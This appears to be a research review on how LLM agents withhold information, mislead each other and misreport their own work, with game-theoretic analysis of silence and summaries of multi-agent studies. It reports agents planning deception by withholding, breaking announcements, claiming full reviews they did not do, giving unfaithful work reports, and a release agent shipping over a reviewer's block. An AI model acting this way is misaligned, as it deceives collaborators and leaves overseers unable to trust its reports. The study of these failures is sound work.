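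An agent could use the same reasoning. Ghosh's protocol lets A attach proof, in about a second, that the billing tests passed. If A wants B to approve its change and sends no proof, B should suspect that the tests failed. B could also ask for a tool-generated list of the fields renamed in the change, and treat a missing list as a sign of a rename.

B can rely on A's silence only if disclosure is free, B can verify what A discloses, and B knows that A has the information. With cheap talk, A could claim a 5 whatever its number. Suppose half of the senders, chosen at random, cannot show their number. A silent sender might then have any number, and the receiver's best guess is about 2.6. Senders with a 3 or more still do better to show it if they can, but those with a 1 or a 2 do better to stay silent, because the receiver can't tell them from the senders that had no choice.

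This is a serious limit for language-model agents, which often leave things out because they didn't notice them or didn't know that anyone cared. When innocent omissions are more common, B can infer less from any one of them, and A can more safely leave something out on purpose. A rule that A must attach a tool-generated list to every change would remove the innocent explanation for an omission.

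The receiver also has to be sceptical, and people often aren't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game much like the one above. Senders saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it, but couldn't lie about it. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed a higher number, while receivers earned more when their guess was accurate.

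Senders reported the high numbers and often withheld the low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. Unravelling stopped partway because senders gained by withholding low numbers. Receivers were not sceptical enough mainly when they didn't get repeated feedback on what silent senders had been hiding. The participants were people, so the results don't show how language models would behave, but they do suggest giving B a record of how past silences turned out.

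### Putting a number on silence

With such a record, B can estimate how far to rely on A's silence. Suppose 10% of A's changes conflict with B's work, and A reports 80% of those conflicts and never reports one that doesn't exist. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 conflict, and A reports 80 of them. A is silent about the other 20 and about the 900 that don't conflict. So 20 of the 920 changes that A doesn't report, or about 2.2%, conflict with B's work.

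In general, if c is the share of changes that conflict and r is the share of conflicts that A reports, Bayes' rule gives

P(conflict | silence) = c(1 − r) / (1 − cr)

The last column of the table applies the result to a team in which B has ten such peers, all silent, whose changes are independent of each other.

| Conflicts that a peer reports | Conflicts among silent cases | Chance of a conflict after silence | Chance of at least one conflict among ten silent peers |
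|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 of 920 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 30% | 70 of 970 | 7.2% | 53% |
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 65% |

If A reports only 30% of conflicts, its silence lowers the risk from 10% to just 7.2%, so B learns very little. If A reported 80% of conflicts but also warned B about a fifth of its harmless changes, the risk after silence would rise slightly, from 2.2% to 2.7%, because fewer of the silent cases would be harmless. Unread messages have a larger effect. If B left a random third of its messages unread, about the share that Mediratta and colleagues found, A's 80% reporting rate would in effect fall to about 53%, and the risk after apparent silence would be 4.9%.

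B also needs to use the reporting rate for the kind of change at issue. An agent might report nearly all its changes to how functions work but hardly any renamed fields, so B would trust its silence too much if it applied the overall rate to a rename.

Suppose a broken report wastes 30 minutes and rereading the billing file takes one minute. If A reports 80% of conflicts, the expected loss from relying on its silence is about 40 seconds, so B can skip the check. If A reports only 30%, the expected loss is over two minutes, and B should reread the file. With ten silent peers, the expected loss is about six minutes even if each reports 80% of conflicts. If they all work in the same repository, B may be able to check for all their conflicts in one read.

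## Whether agents mislead each other by withholding

B can use A's reporting rate to judge how far to trust A's silence only if A leaves conflicts out by accident. If A withholds on purpose, it will leave out the changes it least wants B to know about. How much B should worry depends on whether language-model agents withhold information to serve a plan.

### A settlement short of water

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* with a simulation in which agents could stay silent. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the simulation in full. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting scout four regions. They share a settlement that starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and uses one of each per round. If either runs out, everyone loses. An agent sees only the region it is in, so only a scout at the river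 can know that a drought will hit it in two rounds.

In each of ten rounds, an agent writes a plan that the other agents never see. It can then send one public and one private message, or neither. After reading the others' messages, it moves, gathers supplies, deposits them in the settlement or stays put. As the game goes on, new supplies appear less often and threats more often.

Each agent also has a one-sentence goal. In aligned groups, all four agents have to ensure the settlement survives. In competitive groups, each agent tries to end with the most resources. Mixed groups have two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that has to visit every region. The study covers 50 games for each kind of group, for a total of 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent in one round).

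| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Share of those with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| Planned deception with no deceptive message, as a share of all agent-rounds | 2.9% | 8.6% | 22.9% |

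The aligned agents look the most deceptive when judged by their messages alone. The agents' private plans suggest the opposite, and these plans are mostly about what to leave out rather than what lies to tell. Shi and colleagues conclude that when agents are allowed to stay silent, those that plan to deceive do so by withholding information, which cannot be detected by checking messages.

The paper's headline figure, that 61–93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, is a share of planned deception, so it doesn't show how much the total amount of planned deception varies. The last row of the table, the product of the two rows above it, shows that planned withholding was about eight times as common in competitive groups as in aligned ones.

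Some of the evidence comes from counting messages and actions, which requires no judgement about deception. Competitive agents sent less than half as many messages as aligned ones. They spent 71% of their actions gathering and 9% depositing, compared with 56% and 17% for aligned agents. But an agent whose only goal is to collect things may send few messages because it has no reason to write, rather than because it is hiding information.

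### What the labels can support

A program with fixed rules labelled each message by comparing it with a log of what the sender had seen for itself. It labelled any report about a region the sender had never visited as fabrication, even if true. In Shi's example, one agent sees five units of gold at the mines and tells a second agent, which counts as fabricating when it passes the news on. By this standard, B would be fabricating if it warned a third agent about the renamed field after only hearing about it from A.

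This rule probably penalizes aligned agents most, because they send twice as many messages as competitive ones and so have more news to pass on. Another rule treats the word "found" as a claim that new supplies have just appeared. The mines hold three units of gold from the start, so an agent that truthfully reported finding gold there could also fail the test.

Relayed news can't explain all of the fabrication, which already stood at 5–15% in the opening round, before any agent had received a message to pass on. It rose to 31–41% by the last round. Shi associates the rise with growing pressure on the settlement, but acknowledges that several things changed at once. Some of the messages counted as fabrication were probably invented, but the senders' plans seldom showed any intent to mislead. The 28.65% figure is therefore little evidence of whether aligned agents deceive each other, and almost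 no evidence of whether they withhold information.

The program labels a message as an omission only if the sender had seen an event and then wrote something like "nothing here", which is a false statement rather than an omission. An agent that reports food but leaves out a coming drought counts as truthful. A would also count as truthful when it announces the tax change but leaves out the rename.

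The evidence for withholding therefore rests on the agents' private plans. Another copy of GPT-5.4 read each plan along with the labels for that round's messages, and decided whether the agent had planned the kind of deception that followed. If an agent planned to withhold information and then sent no message, the round counted as planned deception. Some rounds in which the agent sent a true but incomplete report also counted, so "silence" doesn't describe the result exactly.

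Some of these plans may have come from the instructions, which told agents to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and to write a strategy "including what you will/won't share". An agent that followed these instructions had to think of something to keep back. The judge also didn't see what the agent had observed, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had anything worth reporting.

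Shi compared the judge's decisions with manual labels and puts the judge's false positives below 5%. The comparison supports the judge's reading of the plans, but it can't show what the agents would have planned if nobody had asked them what they would withhold.

The difference between groups is better supported. All agents got the same form, so the form alone can't explain why competitive agents planned deception five times as often as aligned ones. For aligned agents, the evidence is about 58 of 2,000 agent-rounds, few enough that the form could explain them. Even aligned agents had a reason to hide gold, because everyone's instructions said that survivors would be ranked by how much they held.

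The study also doesn't establish that anyone was misled, because it records what senders planned and wrote but not what recipients came to believe. Every aligned and mixed settlement survived, as did 47 of the 50 competitive ones, and planned deception was no more common in the three that died.

### When agents have to announce something

In *When Agents Lie*, agents could not stay silent, because each had to announce an action before choosing one. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude agents kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any agent makes, but broke 61.9% in one where a single volunteer has to accept a lower reward for everyone to benefit.

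Mixing models produced the largest differences in a game about a shared restaurant bill. Each diner orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and all five split the cost equally. The payoffs that the study prints fit a simple rule. If k diners order the expensive meal, then

cheap meal: 3 − 1.2k points; expensive meal: 8 − 1.2k points

A diner therefore always gains by switching to the expensive meal, which adds 5 points and costs the diner 1.2. But if all five switch, each gets 2 points instead of 3. The table shows the average payoffs when one Llama agent joined four agents running on another model.

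| Other four agents | Llama agent announces | Llama agent's payoff | Others' payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | First | 0.82 | 2.37 | 1.55 |
| GPT | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 2.45 |
| Claude | First | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 2.77 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. According to the study, Llama agents treat announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude agents treat them as nonbinding. When the others announce cheap meals, the Llama agent orders one too, then helps pay for four expensive ones. It did worse when it spoke last, although it had heard more announcements by then. *When Agents Lie* reports a largest gap of 5.00 points across all pairings, the maximum possible in the restaurant game.

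The payoffs are more certain than this explanation. They imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive meal almost every time, and that the Llama agent, when it announced first, ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents. So the Llama agent often didn't follow what it heard.

The Llama agent also didn't treat its own announcements as binding. In groups made up only of Llama agents, the agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which benefited everyone. Shi also found that when the Llama agent announced first among Claude agents, its orders matched their announcements 55% of the time, while theirs matched its announcements 80% of the time. If the explanation were right, the Llama agent should have matched the others more than they matched it.

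Accurate announcements did not make agents cooperate either. When GPT and Claude agents played together, about 90% of them began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all still ordered the expensive meal, but now announced it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2.

Shi argues that agents planning to deceive use whatever form of deception the rules allow, so they make false announcements when they must speak and withhold information when they can stay silent. The two experiments are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because they also used different models, goals and tasks. A direct test would run one of these games with and without the option to stay silent.

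### Vague answers and telling silences

Agents that have to speak can also be vague. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) cites work reporting that, before language models, agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to send misleading signals, even in some cooperative games. The paper itself studies 1,100 games of Among Us played by agents running on Llama 3.2. In the game, a few impostors try to eliminate the rest of a crew without being identified, and the players meet to discuss their suspicions and then vote on whom to eject.

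Most deception was equivocation, meaning vague or hedged statements that the speaker can later deny. Outright falsehoods were rare. Deception increased under social pressure but had no reliable link to winning. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and is weak by current standards, so some of the vagueness may be poor writing rather than a tactic. Vague statements can at least be examined, but when a player produced no text, the researchers recorded an abstention, and there is no way to tell from that whether the player was hiding something.

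Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, ran 7,416 games of Mafia with Claude Haiku 4.5. The few mafia members know who the other members are, while the citizens know only their own roles. Everyone votes each day to eliminate a player, and the mafia eliminates a citizen each night.

In all nine group compositions that the researchers compared, players who made simultaneous statements identified the mafia better than players who couldn't speak. With 46 players, five of them mafia, the citizens won 70% of games with statements and 29% without. The rules silenced everyone in the games without statements, so the comparison measures the value of a channel that some hostile players also use, rather than the effect of withholding. Most of the benefit disappeared when players spoke in turn.

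The first games with statements are more relevant to withholding, because players could choose whether to state their role. At first, 91% of citizens stated it, compared with 30% of the mafia. In a 16-player game with three mafia members, these rates mean that about 2.1 mafia members and 1.2 citizens would leave out their role. A player who left it out would have a 64% chance of being in the mafia, compared with 19% for a player picked at random. This fits Huang and Xiao's finding that first-day votes went to mafia members about three times as often as chance would predict.

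After each game, players rewrote private strategy notes for the next one, and within two generations of notes the citizens had stopped stating their roles. This clue was then no longer useful, because a player who left out its role looked no more suspicious than anyone else. Citizens may have stopped because players who stated their role were more likely to be eliminated at night. The unravelling argument assumes that disclosure doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage, but for these citizens it did. A rule that everyone must report something therefore has to protect agents from being harmed by what they report, or honest agents may stop reporting and make dishonest ones harder to detect.

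### Seeing neighbours and hearing their plans

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents build industry and armies while drawing on a common biosphere. If they use it up, everyone loses. In some versions, agents can see their neighbours' status, and in some they declare their next attacks.

A player with r₁ military units defeats a neighbour with r₂ if r₁ is larger. Both lose r₂ units, and the attacker then steals up to r₁ − r₂ units of the neighbour's industry. For example, if a player with five military units attacks a neighbour with three, the attacker keeps two and can steal up to two units of industry.

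When agents could see their neighbours, they attacked more, but they also preserved more of the biosphere and more often survived together. Declared attacks reduced the risk of extinction without suppressing conflict. Agents lied even without permission, and explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing.

Shared state increased attacks, a drawback that the renamed field doesn't show. A player that can see a neighbour's army knows whether an attack would succeed, so it can use the same information to avoid a clash or to choose whom to attack. Declarations were useful even though some were false, perhaps because warnings of attacks help if they are right often enough.

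The experiment doesn't settle whether sight or declarations work better, because a neighbour's current status can't stand in for its next move.

Another part of the experiment more closely resembles B's choice between A's message and the billing file. The researchers falsely told agents that green industry would restore the biosphere, when it only slowed the damage. Agents that could see the biosphere's current level used it up more slowly and lied less. The false claim came from the researchers rather than a peer, but seeing the shared state still limited the harm. A record of whether neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions also helped preserve the biosphere.

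### Scoring a message that nobody sent

A monitor that scores messages one by one can't distinguish a scout that conceals a drought from one with nothing to report, because neither sends a message. Reading agents' private plans may reveal the concealment, but it misses fabricated claims that first appear in the message, as happened with many aligned agents. Shi therefore recommends comparing plans, messages and observations. But a written plan may not reflect what led to the agent's choice.

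In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi and colleagues propose pairing any test for false statements with one that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts. They also describe tests that compare a model's behaviour under different incentives. Researchers could combine the two approaches to measure withholding without reading any plans.

A researcher could have many copies of A rename `customer_id` while B works on its report, and tell half of them that any objection would delay the approval their principal wants. Suppose 80% of the copies without this motive mention the rename, but only 50% of those with it do. Forgetfulness should affect both halves about equally, so the motive would account for the 30-percentage-point difference. The settlement experiment also varied agents' motives, but the competitive goal changed how they spent their time too, so they may have had different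 things to report.

The games can't provide such a figure for working teams because they reward agents for outdoing each other or secretly put some of them on an opposing side. *When Agents Lie* instructed every agent to maximise its own outcome, and it warns against citing its rates as estimates for deployed systems. Two coding agents in the same company have less to gain from each other's failure, and many of their omissions show no sign of a motive.

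The games show that an agent's behavior in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another. The same model did everything it announced in one game and broke most of its announcements in the next, and GPT-5.4 agents planned far more withholding when their goals conflicted. A company whose agents share code reliably should therefore not assume that they will be as open when negotiating with a supplier's agents.

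## How far reports and promises depart from what agents did

In the settlement and restaurant games, some agents could gain by misleading the others. Two agents that write code for the same product usually can't, but their reports and promises are still often wrong. A false report does B the same damage whether or not the sender had a reason to mislead.

### Two agents on one codebase

CooperBench, which Khatua and colleagues released in January 2026, has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents the same starting code and asks each to add a different feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers showed they were compatible by writing joint solutions that pass all the tests. But the features involve overlapping code, so the agents have to coordinate.

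Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both have finished, a program merges their changes. If a plain Git merge fails, the program tries keeping both versions of the conflicting lines, and then uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent attempts both features of each task.

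| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues report that agents using the two strongest models succeeded 25% of the time when working together, roughly half the solo rate. Poor communication can't account for the whole gap. A single agent could see all of its own work, whereas each member of a pair had to rely on its partner's account of half the result. On 46 of the tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

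Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to the final success rate. With a plain Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. After the program tried its other two ways of merging, both rates were 27.9%. Those later steps resolved the conflicts that messages would have prevented, so a team that used only Git would have gained more from sending messages.

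The messages were mostly about who would edit which lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Such plans don't help if the two pieces of code use inconsistent names or values. The prompt may partly explain the focus on lines, because it included instructions to give exact file paths and line numbers but nothing about agreeing on names or default values.

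For example, the pair described earlier that agreed on lines but not on values exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words. One agent had to add a setting, off by default, to a function that groups items by a shared attribute such as city. The other agent told it that the setting was on by default. Neither noticed the mistake, even though the first agent had stated the correct value.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found that communication itself had broken down in 13 of them (26%). In one, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and its partner never answered, so the two continued with different assumptions.

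In 16 runs (32%), an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add two inputs, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to a piece of code, and later reported that both were there. After the merge, the code had only `fallback_processor`, and the tests failed when they used `max_batch_size`.

In the other 21 runs (42%), mentioned earlier, an agent ignored work that its partner had clearly described. In a related example, one agent warned its partner not to add a certain text pattern because the first agent was already adding it. The partner replied that it would add the pattern anyway, and the merged code kept the partner's version, which was wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that such exchanges surprised Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, who had expected models that could "speak English" to coordinate more closely.

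With only 50 runs, the true share of this last kind of failure could be from 29% to 56%, so the ranking of the three causes is uncertain. The categories also overlap, because an agent that ignores a message may break a promise as a result.

Newer systems score much higher. *Relic* (2026) excludes broken feature pairs and gives results for the remaining 469. The best released result for two equal partners was 59.1%, compared with 74.4% for a team with a leader and 79.1% for Relic, a system in which two agents each own one feature. Because of the exclusions, these figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

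In a smaller test, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent succeeded on 26 of 47 pairs of features, two agents in the benchmark's own set-up succeeded on 13, and two agents under Relic succeeded on 28. The gap between one agent and two therefore remained with a better model but closed when the agents worked together differently. Mediratta and colleagues found a similar gap with Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 pairs of contradictory tasks. In one setting where the agents worked in parallel, each agent's code passed its own tests in 98% of runs, but the merged code passed in 38%.

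### Reports of work that agents didn't do

An agent in CooperBench couldn't see the code behind its partner's claims, but an agent reporting on its own work has the evidence in its record of tool calls. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* to test whether agents describe their work accurately.

The study gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a backlog of work into a plan. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered and put no pressure on it to mislead.

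A file counted as read if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Another model then read each agent's report and a list of the unread files, and judged whether the agent had disclosed leaving files unread. The table shows the results as shares of all runs, for five of the models and for all 12 together.

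| Model | Left a file unread | Admitted the gap | Didn't disclose the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit false claim and another 27.5% with an undisclosed gap. In total, 80.4% of incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The two kinds of misleading report call for different precautions. All of Opus 5's misleading reports made explicit false claims. Grok 4.6 seldom claimed a full review that it hadn't done, but it usually didn't say when it had skipped something.

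The earlier calculation about A's silence also applies here. Suppose B receives a review that mentions no unread files. Agents read every file in 366 runs, and in 622 they left files unread without admitting it. If none of the complete reviews mentioned a gap, then 622 of the 988 reports without an admission, or 63%, came from incomplete reviews. The risk of an incomplete review was 68% before B opened the report, so B learns almost nothing from the lack of an admission. For Luna, the risk falls only from 78% to 77%, while for Opus 5 it falls from 61% to 48%.

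The unread files often mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, at 76.8%, but admissions were more common in a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder to find. The mix of tasks therefore affects these figures and may also explain some of the difference between the first two groups.

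Delegating work to subagents, helper agents that do part of a task and report back, didn't make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs with Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Using them generally led to more complete reviews, but among the reviews that remained incomplete, 83–100%, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without. One possible reason is that the main agent repeats what its subagents tell it. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

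Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete. If graders can't tell whether an agent did the work, they may score an honest admission lower than a confident false claim. Agents would then make false reports without planning to mislead any particular reader, but the study didn't test this idea.

The study also doesn't show how often agents misreport their work on everyday tasks. The researchers used large collections of files and spread the evidence across them, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

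### Mistakes in ordinary work reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 reports sampled from real sessions in which developers used coding agents on public code. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what they supported. Most of these reports had more than one such claim. The researchers also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 individual claims, and its published scores imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.

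To find out what the mistakes were, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. For instance, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the changes never reached the pull request the user was waiting for.

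In another case, an agent tested a plug-in by starting it with a stand-in for the program that would normally run it. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

Some reports relied on evidence about the wrong version. After pushing a fix, one agent said that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Like the out-of-date evidence that Ghosh's protocol accepted, this evidence was real but didn't support the claim, so B has to check which version the evidence describes.

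Correcting these mistakes took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded computer time. The median time was under six minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the average. In one of the simpler cases, an agent added four items to a six-item to-do list and reported a total of 14.

Yang and colleagues warn that their 37.24% figure applies only to the reports they sampled, not to all coding agents. The developers had chosen to publish their logs and worked on public code, so they may not be typical. The 339 challenged claims probably also overrepresent mistakes that users notice easily, such as a feature that doesn't work.

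Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, studied a live platform with 19 agents, where a coordinating agent announces to other agents when it has fixed a fault, often with the word "PASS". They found ten announcements about specific code changes and searched the named file for each change. They couldn't confirm four of the ten.

None of these four fixes was completely missing, however. In two cases, the code was in a different file from the one named. In the third, it was in a file with the right name, in a folder the search didn't cover. In the fourth, the relevant text was present, and the researchers couldn't reproduce their decision to fail it. They also didn't run the code, so they didn't establish that the six confirmed fixes worked.

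Ten claims from one platform are too few to support a general failure rate. Lei and Lei also operate the coordinating agent themselves and did all the checking. The cases are more useful for showing that an announcement can correctly describe the work but give the wrong location for it. A peer that checked the named file would find no fix there and might wrongly conclude that the agent had made up the fix.

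### Evidence lost before it arrives

Even if A knows exactly what it did, B may fail to use that knowledge. A has to choose the relevant fact and send it in enough detail, and B has to read the message and use it correctly. If each of the four steps goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, B uses the fact correctly about 66% of the time.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested several of these steps separately, using small models and artificial tasks with known answers. In one task, one agent knows which kind of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which kind arrived. If there are two equally likely kinds, each agent can truthfully report only a 50% chance that the delivery is right, and combining these reports still gives 50%. If the agents instead report which kind was ordered and which kind arrived, they can tell whether the delivery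 is right.

Chu and Shen measure what such a summary loses with a penalty for poor predictions. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the true outcome. The loss is then

Δ = R(reports) − R(evidence)

where R(reports) is the lowest average penalty that anyone could achieve from the agents' probabilities alone, and R(evidence) is the lowest they could achieve from all the underlying facts. In the connector example, R(reports) is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and R(evidence) is 0.

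The researchers also gave models a version of this task that added requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Two of the three models had calculated their own probabilities perfectly, so their errors came from the summary. But summaries don't always lose information. When three agents had independent sensor readings about a machine, their probabilities were enough to calculate the exact combined answer.

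In the running example, A might tell B that its change is unlikely to affect the report. This may be A's honest estimate, but B needs to know that `customer_id` is now `account_id`, which an estimate of the risk doesn't include.

A sender may also have the right fact but not know that the recipient needs it. In another task, one agent had an error code, and its partner had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. A message could hold only 64 tokens. The first agent got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when its partner sent entries without knowing the code, and in all 100 when it sent its partner the code first.

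Asking first gave no advantage when the partner's code was compact enough to fit the whole manual into one message. It also doesn't help if an agent forgets to ask. With Gemma 4, a small Google model, the first agent left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the partner just sent what it could. Coding agents can face the same choice. B could ask A which names it has changed, or A could attach a short list of them to every message, so A doesn't have to guess what B will use.

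Sending everything also has a drawback, because the model that receives it may not have enough room for the reasoning needed to find a particular fact. When the manual had 1,024 entries in the compact code, all of it fitted into a 256-token message, but a larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when the researchers allowed it eight times as much text for reasoning.

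### Messages that recipients miss or forget

CooperBench put each message straight into the recipient's next prompt. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents with many conversations can't read and keep everything. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra organised up to 20 meetings at once. After two rounds of replies, it had to propose new times for one of them.

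With 20 meetings and all the replies available, about 11% of the organiser's proposals included times that someone had already rejected. When its memory was limited and it dropped the oldest messages first, the figure was 97%. Keeping whole conversations reduced this to 80%, and letting the model choose which conversations to keep reduced it to 58%. To the invitees, the organiser would have seemed to ignore their answers, but it no longer had them.

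Sreedhar and colleagues chose memory limits that would force the organiser to forget, and the results changed with the wording of the instructions, so the figures don't predict how an ordinary agent would perform. Keeping every message used 10.5 times as many tokens as retrieving just the relevant conversation. A coding agent might avoid both the forgetting and the extra token use by looking up old messages when it needs them.

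Too much text can also distract an agent from a message it has read. In a test where an agent had to respond to one request, 32 additional messages reduced GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 93% to 77%. The larger models had no comparable loss.

Other requests went unread because the researchers sent so many unwanted messages that agents reading in order of arrival never reached the genuine ones. Some agents instead first read messages from senders who had paid a refundable deposit, which only genuine senders did in this test. These agents found the genuine requests, but an attacker could have got ahead of genuine senders by paying a larger deposit.

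Losses grow when agents have to pass a message on. In a network of 1,005 agents, with half of them using deposits, requests sent directly found 42% as many suitable partners as they did when every agent used deposits. Requests that agents had to forward found only 5% as many. If each recipient reads a request with probability p, the chance that it gets through h recipients is roughly

pʰ

When every agent used deposits, forwarded requests went through an average of 3.7 recipients. With p at one half, this gives about 8%, not far from the 5% in the simulation. The same problem would affect a warning about a renamed field if it had to go from A to B through several other agents.

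An agent can break its promises even when it has the full history. In another simulation, an agent received up to 20 invitations and had to avoid offering hours that it had already promised to other meetings. Every case had a free hour, yet the agent offered a promised one in 60–69% of cases. Yao and colleagues had found agents that seemed to lose track of their own proposals, but this agent's earlier replies were all in the text that it had just read.

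A short list of promised hours worked better than the full history. With 20 invitations, it reduced conflicting replies to 28%. The list only gathered in one place the promises that the agent had already written across many conversations.

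## Whether agents check each other, and what checking costs

Agents often overclaim, so a peer that relies on their reports has good reason to check them. Some checks take little effort, such as rereading the billing file or testing a claim in a proof-carrying message. But the peer still has to decide to check, and then act on what it finds.

### Claims that nobody tests

The broadest evidence on whether agents check each other comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, which a team led by Salesforce researchers released in October 2026. The paper covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, in which small groups of agents drafted legal documents, handled customers' requests, responded to security incidents, traded goods and negotiated contracts. Each agent ran in its own container, with its own documents, passwords and tools, and acted for its own principal. It could find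 its peers in a directory and message them, but it couldn't open their files. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6.

The researchers compared what each agent wrote with logs of what it had done, and scored the finished work separately. From this they identified 20 kinds of failure. Five are failures to find the right peer or pass work on properly, and five are mismatches between what agents believe or put on record, such as two parties filing different versions of the same deal. Four concern verification, and six concern conduct, such as revealing a principal's secrets or claiming an approval that nobody gave.

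The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. Agents did sometimes redo a calculation. In one negotiation, the buyer's agent calculated the contract figures itself before filing them, rather than copying the seller's. Recalculating can catch an arithmetic mistake, but not a false figure that the seller supplied at the start.

The zero isn't a rate, because the study doesn't count how many times an agent had a usable check available and didn't use it. An agent couldn't open a document in a peer's container, so often it could only have asked again or requested the original. The study also relied partly on automated tagging, which may have missed some cases, and it presents its results as evidence of which failures occur, not how often.

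Agents were better at comparing a claim with evidence they already had, but often failed to use the result. One shopping agent needed eight tents. The merchant's agent told it that only two were left and that restocking would take 18 days. The shopping agent noticed that this conflicted with a public list of shipments from the same warehouse and asked how many tents the warehouse held. The merchant's agent wouldn't say, and the shopping agent gave up without buying anything, even though the warehouse had 40 tents.

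Another agent, reviewing the security of a software release, drew a better conclusion from a refusal. It asked the release agent whether the update contained a particular malicious package. The release agent declined to answer, so the reviewer decided to block the release, much as a sceptical receiver assumes the worst when a sender withholds its number. The release agent shipped the update anyway, because nothing in the set-up enforced the reviewer's decision.

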